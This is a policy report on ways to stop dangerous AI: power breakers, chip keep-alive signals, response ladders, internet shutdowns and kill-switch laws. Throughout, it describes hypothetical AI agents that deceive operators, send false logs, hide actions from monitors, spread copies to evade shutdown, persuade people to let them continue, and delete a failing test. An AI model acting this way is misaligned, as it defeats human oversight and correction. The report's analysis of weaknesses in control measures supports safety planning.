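At the reactor's operating pressure, 21 megawatts boils away about 50 tonnes of water an hour, and pumps or condensers have to keep replacing it. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, but its diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment.

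Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. Its designers had made the valves close if they lost control power, so that radioactive steam would not escape from a broken pipe. When the water knocked out the batteries, the valves apparently closed, and this default, which would have been safe if a pipe had leaked, stopped the cooling of an overheating core. Later reconstructions suggest that the fuel began to melt that evening. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by the reactors' own steam, which ran for about three days in Unit 2 and a day and a half in Unit 3 before those cores melted as well. Hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in several of the reactor buildings.

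The control rods at Fukushima stopped the reaction in seconds and needed no power to do so, but cooling the reactors required power or working valves long afterwards. Workers pumped in seawater and later built new cooling systems. The Japanese government did not declare the reactors stable until 16 December 2011, nine months after the shutdown. A plan for halting a process therefore has to cover anything the process has already started. Switching off an AI system, for example, would not remove programs it had installed on other people's computers.

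## Cutting power and networks to stop AI

A computer without electricity cannot run an AI model, however capable the model is. The most literal proposal for an AI circuit breaker relies on that fact. Rosenfeld published it in his personal newsletter in September 2026, building on an idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an "off switch" for AI and a coordinated international halt. Rosenfeld gives no costs or wiring plans and asks readers to help develop the idea. But the proposal is specific enough to test, and several of its problems would affect any plan to stop AI by cutting the power.

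### A cut-off every week

Rosenfeld proposes fitting mechanical breakers, with no connection to the internet, to every large data centre, every major internet provider and mobile carrier, and every large network node, including those that governments and institutions run for themselves. Once a week, at the same moment worldwide, each breaker would trip unless a human operator at the site had acted within the previous three hours. He sees it as an advantage that no company would have to slow its research, since he doubts that companies in an arms race will slow down voluntarily.

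The response delay can slightly exceed a week. If the operators confirm three hours before a cut-off and a danger begins a minute later, it can continue for almost 171 hours, until the following week's cut-off. Anything that doubles at least every two days would grow more than tenfold in that time. A daily cut-off would shorten the longest delay to 27 hours, but operators would have to confirm seven times as often.

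The breaker also has no sensor. It cuts the power only when an operator doesn't give the weekly confirmation, so it works if the operators are dead, locked out or deliberately refusing. Rosenfeld hopes that AI systems aware of the breakers would hesitate before "eliminating the hands they need to keep the power on". Needing the operators might deter an AI from killing them, but it also gives the AI a reason to deceive them, because they will keep confirming if it can make everything look normal.

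Even if nobody has deceived them, operators may not know when to refuse. An engineer at a mobile carrier can't see what is happening in an AI company's training run, and would confirm as usual unless someone sent a warning. An engineer who did refuse would switch off only one site. To stop an AI system running in many places, thousands of people would have to refuse in the same week, so the scheme needs a trusted alarm that reaches all of them. Rosenfeld doesn't describe such an alarm, though he says nobody can guarantee that people would foresee an emergency or use the breakers in response.

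He suggests using cryptographically protected software switches until the hardware is ready, but that would give up the idea's main strength, which is protection from remote attack. Mechanical breakers can stick if they have not moved for years, so sites would have to test theirs by letting them trip, perhaps a few sites at a time.

### Backup power and hidden sites

Data centres are built to survive power cuts. When the grid fails, batteries usually carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Tripping a breaker where the grid supply enters the building would trigger the same backup, so the breaker has to sit between the backup sources and the computers. Rosenfeld's phrase "power input(s)" could mean either position, but the photograph on his post shows a power distribution unit, which usually sits on the computers' side of the batteries. A large data centre has many of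 these units, and its servers often have two separate power feeds, so each site would need many breakers, all of which would have to open.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The US government relied on this ability in July 2026, when the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their own generators during a heatwave, which freed grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

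Some future data centres may not use the grid at all. Haq (2026) reports in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* that by October 2026 developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, mainly to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. Developers may never build many of these plants, but any they do build would keep running if a utility cut power. To shut one down, someone would have to go to the site or get the operator to cooperate.

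Inspectors would also need a good list of sites, which they don't have. *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data* (Sattler, 2026) describes a critical lack of data on the number, size and location of American data centres. Some owners conceal planned locations for security or commercial reasons. Colgan and colleagues add that inference takes far less computing power than training, so the sites able to run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those able to create it. Rosenfeld exempts sites below a minimum amount of storage but doesn't give a figure. A high minimum would exempt many places where a copied model could run, while a low one would cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

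Countries can also refuse to adopt the breakers. Hale reported that the British government rejected a kill switch, which suggests that some would refuse. Rosenfeld proposes introducing the breakers country by country, under standards from an international body. Until every country had joined, an AI could copy itself to one without breakers, much as the simulated worms got round incomplete filters.

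### Forgotten confirmations

Since the breakers also cover internet providers and mobile carriers, one forgotten confirmation could cut off hospitals, banks and emergency phone lines. If there were 10,000 sites and each operator forgot only once in 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years, an average of five sites would still lose power by mistake every week.

A second operator at each site would help, but the rule for combining their decisions matters. The table assumes that each operator forgets independently at that rate. The last column describes a real emergency in which every operator means to refuse but an AI has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each one into confirming.

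| Rule for keeping the power on | Accidental cuts among 10,000 sites | Sites still running in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One operator confirms | 5 a week | 1,000 |
| Either of two operators confirms | 1 in about 8 years | 1,900 |
| Both operators must confirm | 10 a week | 100 |

This is the trade-off between false trips and missed dangers. A sensible designer might let either operator alone keep a mobile carrier running, because a false trip there could kill people, but let a large AI data centre run only if both agree. Rosenfeld's plan treats all these sites alike, which is probably its easiest fault to correct.

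The proposal also lacks a restart rule. After a worldwide shutdown, engineers would have to agree on whether it was safe to switch back on, without the internet or most mobile phones. Rosenfeld notes that older broadcast systems would have to work during a shutdown, but radio and television carry messages in only one direction. If each operator could decide alone when to switch back on, one impatient company might restart the system that the others were trying to stop.

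### A message every minute

Mark Nitzberg described to Hall a keep-alive signal that the authorities would send every minute. It would control data-centre chips rather than whole buildings, so phone networks and hospital computers would stay on. The authorities could stop every chip at once by no longer sending the signal, without having to persuade thousands of operators to cooperate.

Such a message would have to be impossible to forge. The usual method is a digital signature, which the authorities would create with a secret key and the chip would check with the matching public key. Each message would also need a time or serial number, or an attacker could record a genuine one and replay it indefinitely. The chip would have to check messages in hardware that the AI's software could not alter.

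The central sender would be the weak point. A service that works 99.99 per cent of the time still fails for about 53 minutes a year, and any failure lasting longer than a minute would stop every chip that depends on it. Engineers could let chips run for an hour after the last message, but a fast-growing danger could then continue for that hour too. If someone stole the secret key, they could keep the chips running against the authorities' wishes. The authorities are also as open to deception as Rosenfeld's operators, and will keep sending the messages if they see no danger.

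Versions of the idea predate the 2026 debate. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. According to Scribner, similar technology already exists, but the think tank said it would need hardening against skilled attackers, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to put it in every chip. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes another report from that time, which favoured control at the chip level partly because so few companies make the hardware. A government could regulate Nvidia, AMD and Intel much more easily than every owner of a server. But it could not easily add the mechanism to chips already in use, so coverage would grow only as owners replaced them.

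Castro (2024) argued in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* that these switches would impose considerable costs on American chipmakers, make their products less competitive, and leave users at home and abroad worried that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computers. The worry about shutdowns looks more reasonable since June 2026, when an American order in effect shut down two Anthropic models worldwide. It also matters for safety, because buyers who fear a foreign kill switch have a reason to buy chips without one.

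A data centre could have other controls besides an off switch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and external measurements that show what kind of work the machines are doing. Slower connections would hamper large training runs, which need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, without affecting smaller jobs. External measurements could serve as the breaker's sensor, but telling training from inference would still not show whether either was dangerous.

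### Choosing how much to cut

Disconnecting a whole building is rarely the best first response. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), map where someone could interrupt an AI system, from the chips and buildings to the software and networks through which it acts. At each level, an operator can make a narrow or broad cut. On a network, they can block one address or sever the links between many. In a data centre, they can cut off anything from one chip to the entire site. In software, MuleSoft's kill switch blocks the credentials an agent needs.

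Each kind of cut has to be made by whoever has technical control over it, which may not be the company that built the AI. Before ordering a halt, officials therefore have to find out where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

CSET recommends matching the halt to the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial AI service, the provider can block the person's address or account. If an agent has escaped from its test environment without the company noticing, different owners may need to make several broader cuts. This is good advice when responders understand the incident, but they rarely do in the first hours of a serious one.

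Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the most precise at the bottom and the power cut at the top:

| Response | Who would carry it out | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect from networks, cancel credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI holds accounts that nobody knows about |
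| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force networks to disconnect it | Internet providers and exchanges | One path stays open |
| Cut grid power | Utility or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

They illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates its own accounts and sends the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted version. The agent is in one identifiable place, so cutting the power might stop it, but the cut could also hit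 other tenants unless the breaker isolated only the rented machines.

According to the paper, an AI could cause several shutdown measures to fail together, for instance by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by corrupting the systems that would carry it out. This makes the chance that they all fail much higher than if their failures were independent. The paper makes an important exception for an agent that can move to other computers faster than anyone can detect it and order a shutdown, because cutting power is unlikely to stop it.

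Trying the less disruptive responses first also takes time. If each of the first five responses takes an hour to try, the power cut comes five hours after the first attempt begins. A danger that doubles every hour will have grown 32-fold by then. When a danger is growing fast, officials should start with a more disruptive response.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control from cases where an AI deliberately resists being stopped. In an accident, many AI agents might compete for computing power or money faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the flash crash. Breaking the links between the agents ends the problem, because none of them is trying to defeat the halt. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases at the company, national and global levels. An AI that deliberately resists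 will adapt to each measure, so he recommends planning a series of increasingly severe steps against it.

The distinction is sound, but nobody may know at first which kind of incident they are facing. In an exercise run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was to establish who was behind the attack. A narrow automatic cut is useful partly because it can take effect before anyone knows who is responsible. Suspending an agent's credentials for an hour does little harm, whichever kind of incident it turns out to be.

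Restarting is also more dangerous when the halted process is an adversary. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI could leave dormant copies on many devices or persuade people to let it continue, and that lifting the containment before removing the AI would bring back the original danger. He therefore recommends removing the threat before restarting, which may take far longer than the original halt.

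### Three last resorts

Cutting off an AI at one known site is easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall. Doing so globally, he said, is "an almost impossible thing to do". He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen by September 2026, provided defenders knew where the system was running. Scribner reports that, according to OpenAI, its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, but early warning matters because an AI is easiest to cut off while it is running at only one site.

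In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes that a rogue AI has spread or soon will spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. He considers only measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and quickly, which leaves three: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and AI tools that attack the rogue system.

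A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires below. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre piece of metal, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres often have similar protection.

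The pulse also weakens with distance. One explosion would produce more than three quarters of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulse could also wreck the power grid while the AI survived on shielded machines, leaving people less able to fight it.

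Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable. He suggests that where defenders can identify the targets, they would do better to cut power to a group of data centres or to a region.

The internet has no central switch because it consists of many separately owned networks. These networks use the border gateway protocol to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew their routes together, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, many of these providers are outside the United States, and automatic systems that watch for faults would probably try to reverse the change. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

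The domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, is an easier target. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 operators, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But these servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store their answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. Even once lookups failed, the machines would still be connected, and an AI could reach them using stored numerical addresses. The internet would look dead to most people, because they rely on names, but it would still work for an AI, much as a circuit stays live when a household breaker opens only the neutral wire.

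Physically cutting the internet would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer judges it impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key cable groups could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and links within countries would remain.

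A partial cut could still slow an AI that was copying itself. If its weights fill one terabyte, sending a copy takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days if the cut leaves only 10 megabits a second. The cut would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, because short messages between them would hardly slow down. Vermeer says none of the three ways of shutting down the internet would remove the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

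Vermeer describes two kinds of program that defenders might release against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system and delete it. Both would need to break into other people's computers, keep running there and adapt to counterattacks.

The hunter would have to be capable enough to win and still remain under human control, and Vermeer thinks these requirements may conflict. Its best advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a built-in kill switch so that people could clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against them.

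Computer worms provide a small precedent. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Its traffic clogged company and government networks, and owners had to remove it as well. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

The order of these measures matters. Vermeer gives an example in which defenders release the hunting programs first and shut down the internet afterwards. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper, puts containment before removal. Cutting the networks first slows the AI's spread but keeps the hunting programs from reaching it, while releasing the programs first gives the AI more time to spread. Neither paper settles which drawback is worse, and the answer probably depends on how fast the AI can copy itself.

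### What large outages cost

Past outages give some idea of the harm a broad halt would do, though all were smaller and most were accidents. On 14 August 2003, a grid failure cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada, some of them for days. A joint task force of the two governments cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

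Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access for five days in early 2011, during the uprising against President Mubarak. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day, which was roughly 3 to 4 per cent of the country's daily output. The estimate covered lost telecommunications and internet services but not lost tourism, online trade or call-centre work. A rich country today would probably lose a larger share, because much more of its work and payments depend on the internet.

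Cutting a network can delay its own repair, as an outage in Canada did on 8 July 2022. A faulty change at Rogers, a large telecommunications company, disconnected more than 12 million customers for most of a day. Debit payments failed across the country, and some people could not call emergency services. Rogers's engineers had trouble coordinating because their phones and internet connections ran on the broken network. If Rosenfeld's breakers tripped, the engineers restarting thousands of sites could all face the same difficulty at once.

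Switching machines off can be much faster than switching them back on. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

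A simultaneous cut to data centres could also cause a wider blackout. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that very large data centres take at least 10 per cent of the electricity sold in four or more American states. Grid operators have to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If a tenth of demand vanished at once, generators would speed up, and some might disconnect to avoid damage. Homes and hospitals could then lose power. Rosenfeld's requirement that all the breakers trip at the same time increases this risk. Tripping them in groups, a few minutes apart, would reduce it and add little delay.

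A broad halt can be justified even if it does great harm, as long as the danger is large enough. The threshold in the first section applies to a halt that always works. If a halt works only with probability s, and does harm F whether or not the danger is real, it is worth carrying out when p × s × M exceeds F, where p is the chance that the danger is real and M is the harm of missing it. Suppose a worldwide internet shutdown costs a tenth of the world's output for ten days, or about $300 billion, and the danger would destroy a year's output, about $110 trillion. If the shutdown is certain to work, it is justified when the chance that the danger is real is above about 0.3 per cent. If it has a one in ten chance of working, the threshold rises to about 3 per cent. If the shutdown would hamper the defenders more than the AI, it isn't justified however likely the danger is.

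These figures leave out deaths, which would outweigh the lost output in a long enough power cut. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains and that losing power could cut off life support. He wants governments to prepare for a halt by securing food and medicine supplies and adding spare capacity to the power system. This would reduce F, so officials could justify a halt on weaker evidence. He also expects leaders to be more willing to order a halt if they know the harm will be manageable. The food stocks and spare generators would also help in a storm or an ordinary blackout.

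## Laws that let officials order an AI shut down

If a company wants to keep its AI running, an off switch is of limited use unless somebody has the legal right to order a halt. The United States has no law written for that purpose. When the Commerce Department wanted to keep foreigners away from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to rely on an export law. Legislators in Washington and officials in California have since proposed proper procedures. The most detailed proposal, a House bill, sets out what would trigger an order and who would decide, but it has no rule for restarting the AI, and its deadlines could let a danger grow for weeks.

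### California's vetoed shutdown clause

California came close to requiring an off switch for large AI models in 2024. SB 1047, which the legislature passed that August, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the finished model and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. Without that limit, the clause would in effect have banned publishing model weights, because developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to shut down any model a customer was training or running on them.

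SB 1047 would have let the developer decide when to use the shutdown switch. A state official would have needed a court order to force a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has no shutdown clause but requires developers to report serious incidents. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, they have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat.

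### Who the federal bill covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would use its powers through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at going U.S. cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates.

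The bill can also cover a company that builds a product around someone else's model, because it includes anyone who operates a system that incorporates the technology. In *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, TechTarget therefore expects the bill to reach major AI developers and systems builders, but few others. It advises corporate technology chiefs to consider shutdown capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors before any law requires them.

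If the revenue test is read literally, every new model is exempt at first. A model that goes on sale in March 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so the bill could not apply to it before January 2028, and by then its maker may have replaced it. Homeland Security could prevent this by treating successive models as one technology. The bill requires the department to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

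The $100 million test could also become outdated. If officials apply current prices, a system that cost $150 million in 2026 would fall outside the definition once computing became a third cheaper, while remaining just as dangerous. The Dow thresholds of 1988 had the opposite problem, because smaller percentage falls could trigger them as the index rose. It therefore helps that the bill legally requires revision.

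### Four capabilities and four kinds of incident

The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Unlike SB 1047, it does not mention training, so a company could comply with a switch that stops a model from answering customers but does not stop the training of a larger successor.

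Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. Companies might slow the system's output, limit its computing power or disable one dangerous capability before suspending or stopping it. They might also move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, which would help a hospital that relied on the newest model for scheduling. The department would have to weigh the risk that any of these measures would disrupt critical infrastructure.

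The power to issue orders is narrower. The Secretary may issue one only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, and a credible risk of one is not enough. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the power too broadly, as covering models that the government deems too dangerous.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The third is an AI system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing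 its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The trigger can come earlier than the words "has occurred" suggest, because only the test for deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. For example, an AI that hides its actions from a monitor could meet the definition before it has hurt anyone. But such a broad definition would also produce many false trips. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a fault, and the agent deletes the software test that revealed it. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. If a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and do something like this once in a million tasks, the company would have ten reportable incidents a day, or 3,650 a year, and officials would soon stop reading the reports carefully.

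The bill's text does not fit either of the two episodes that prompted it very well, though its sponsors say it deals with both. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, whose hacking abilities were so advanced that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly". Under the bill, however, an advanced ability counts as an incident only if the model hides it. The other episode is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. All four of the bill's definitions exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

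Government lawyers could argue that the testing exclusion stopped applying when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion still applied. Congress could settle this with one sentence stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects anything outside the test.

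### Twenty-one days in March

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident and can require any of the four capabilities. The company must then preserve the model weights and the system's activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials check the confirmation by audit or inspection and send a report to Congress.

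An imagined case illustrates how long this could take. On 1 March, an AI agent that orders supplies for hospitals begins renting servers to run copies of itself and hides the bills from its maker's monitoring software. It starts with one server, and the number doubles every three days.

| Date | Event | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent rents its first server | Start of the case |
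| 4 March | An engineer notices a hidden bill | Assumption |
| 19 March | The company reports the incident | The bill's 15-day limit |
| 21 March | Homeland Security orders a shutdown | Assumption: two days to consult and decide |
| 22 March | The company completes the shutdown | Assumption: one day |

During the 21-day response delay, the agent's servers double seven times, to 128. If the company had reported the incident on the day the engineer noticed it, the delay would have been six days and the agent would have had four servers. Under a 24-hour limit like the one in SB 53 for imminent threats, it would have had about five. The bill has no shorter limit of this kind, even for an incident that is killing people, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

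A victim or a newspaper could alert officials before the company reports. The company could also use its own switch on 4 March, but the bill would not require it to act before an order. An order therefore matters most when the company is slow or unwilling to act, and that kind of company is also the most likely to report on the last permitted day.

The order takes effect before any appeal. In the imagined case, the company would have until 23 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the shutdown would continue in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have until 20 May to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The court could suspend the order under its ordinary rules, but the bill sets no deadline for its decision.

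The bill does not say how an order ends. It sets no expiry date, no safety test that the company could pass and no deadline for officials to review the order. After the 48 hours for a petition have passed, the company has no stated right to show Homeland Security that it has fixed the fault. By contrast, after the halts of March 2020, American exchanges knew to the minute when share trading would resume and had rehearsed the restart. The requirement to preserve the weights does keep a restart possible and gives investigators something to examine.

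### Fines, and a switch that nobody has tried

Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the ordinary rules, such as the duty to report, and up to $20 million for each day it defied an order. The larger fine would be ruinous for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. The largest AI companies earn more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, so paying the fine would cost them less than losing all sales. The department would also have to give notice and offer a hearing before it fined anyone. The bill's other remedy is a quicker and stronger threat to the largest companies. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the order, and a judge could punish defiance as contempt.

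A shutdown switch that does not work is a harder problem than a company that refuses to use one. The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down an AI, but not to test it, and it provides for an official check only after an order. It also excuses any violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that first learned during an emergency that its switch did not work might therefore not have broken any rule. The department could require regular drills through its regulations, and it should, because exchanges found two serious faults in their restart plans by preparing for a rehearsal.

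Homeland Security would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down an AI system. The standards would be due 180 days after enactment, 90 days after the deadline for the binding rules they are meant to help companies meet.

### What an order could not reach

In the imagined case, the maker switches off its own servers on 22 March. The agent's 128 rented servers may keep running, because the agent rented them through accounts under other names that the maker does not control. The Secretary can give orders only to the covered company at issue. A cloud provider that only rents out machines would probably not count as a covered company, and the bill lacks SB 1047's separate duty for companies that run computing clusters. Officials would have to find the cloud provider and persuade it to help, or go to court.

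Weights that other people hold raise a similar problem. A company that publishes a model's weights may also sell access to the model and earn enough to fall under the bill. It could stop inference on its own machines but not on anyone else's. The bill does not make clear whether stopping only its own copies would satisfy the duty to be able to "shut down such technology". If it would, an order would leave most copies running, but if the company had to stop every copy, it could never comply, and no large company could safely publish weights. The bill largely leaves this choice to Homeland Security, which must consider how companies release their weights when it revises the definitions.

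The bill also exempts anyone who runs or shares a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. A company is covered only if it offers the system to others, so a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research would be exempt, however powerful the model. This is a large gap, because a model that helps its maker build the next one may never go on sale, and nobody outside the company would see it misbehave.

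### Rival bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the idea of a committee, saying it would cause delay.

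Paul's objection applies to a mandate with no size threshold. It is much weaker against the House bill, because few medical programs would meet the bill's two financial tests. However, a hospital whose software relied on a large company's model would still lose that model if officials shut it down.

Neither bill has become law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that no vote had been scheduled on Kennedy's proposal, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. Broadband Breakfast reported that the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January,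 when unfinished bills lapse. If that fails, he will be better placed to try again, because Democrats take control of the House in January and have elected him to their fourth-highest post in the chamber.

Another House bill, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders, but a state that cannot demand incident reports would have trouble knowing when to order a shutdown. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws, but she had not yet released its text. Lieu has said that he would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

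### California's second attempt and Britain's refusal

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported on 18 September that Newsom had revived the kill switch idea two years after his veto, in an order to state agencies that followed a run of incidents with rogue AI. The order, N-9-26, set up a group of experts to consider, among other things, how companies and the state could make sure that somebody could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm.

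On 18 November, California published a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes expanded incident reporting, a power to cap AI's work on improving itself, and independent testing during training and development and after release.

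These recommendations address two weaknesses of the federal bill. If an independent party has to verify a shutdown procedure, a company is less likely to discover in an emergency that the procedure doesn't work. If testing begins during training, the state may learn about a dangerous model before the company sells it. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), a summary of the governor's press release, quotes Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the report, as saying that an AI company's cafeteria faces more oversight than its models do. Kitchen inspectors can close a cafeteria on the spot, but they work from a list of specific hazards, such as a broken refrigerator, and nobody has written an equally specific list for AI.

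The California plan is only a set of recommendations, which the Legislature would have to turn into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a different governor would sign or veto the bill. The law would have to define an emergency and name the official who declares one. If California ordered an AI company based in the state to shut down a model, users everywhere could lose it, much as the Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals affected everyone.

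Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The headline of Hale's report quotes the objection that a country with such a switch is "still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". This is a fair point about an AI that has already escaped, because a British order could not stop copies running in Virginia or Texas. The objection is weaker for smaller dangers, because the power to suspend a faulty AI service in Britain would at least protect British customers, just as a country can ground an aircraft it did not build.

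| Proposal | Who could order a halt | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer, or a court at the state's request | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | One senator stopped its fast passage |
| California's November plan | The state | Needs a law |

### Who should decide

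A company usually learns of trouble first and understands its own system best, which is the best argument for Kennedy's approach. The main argument against it, made by Michael Vermeer of RAND, is that a company has little reason to use a switch that halts its own business, so it will probably wait too long.

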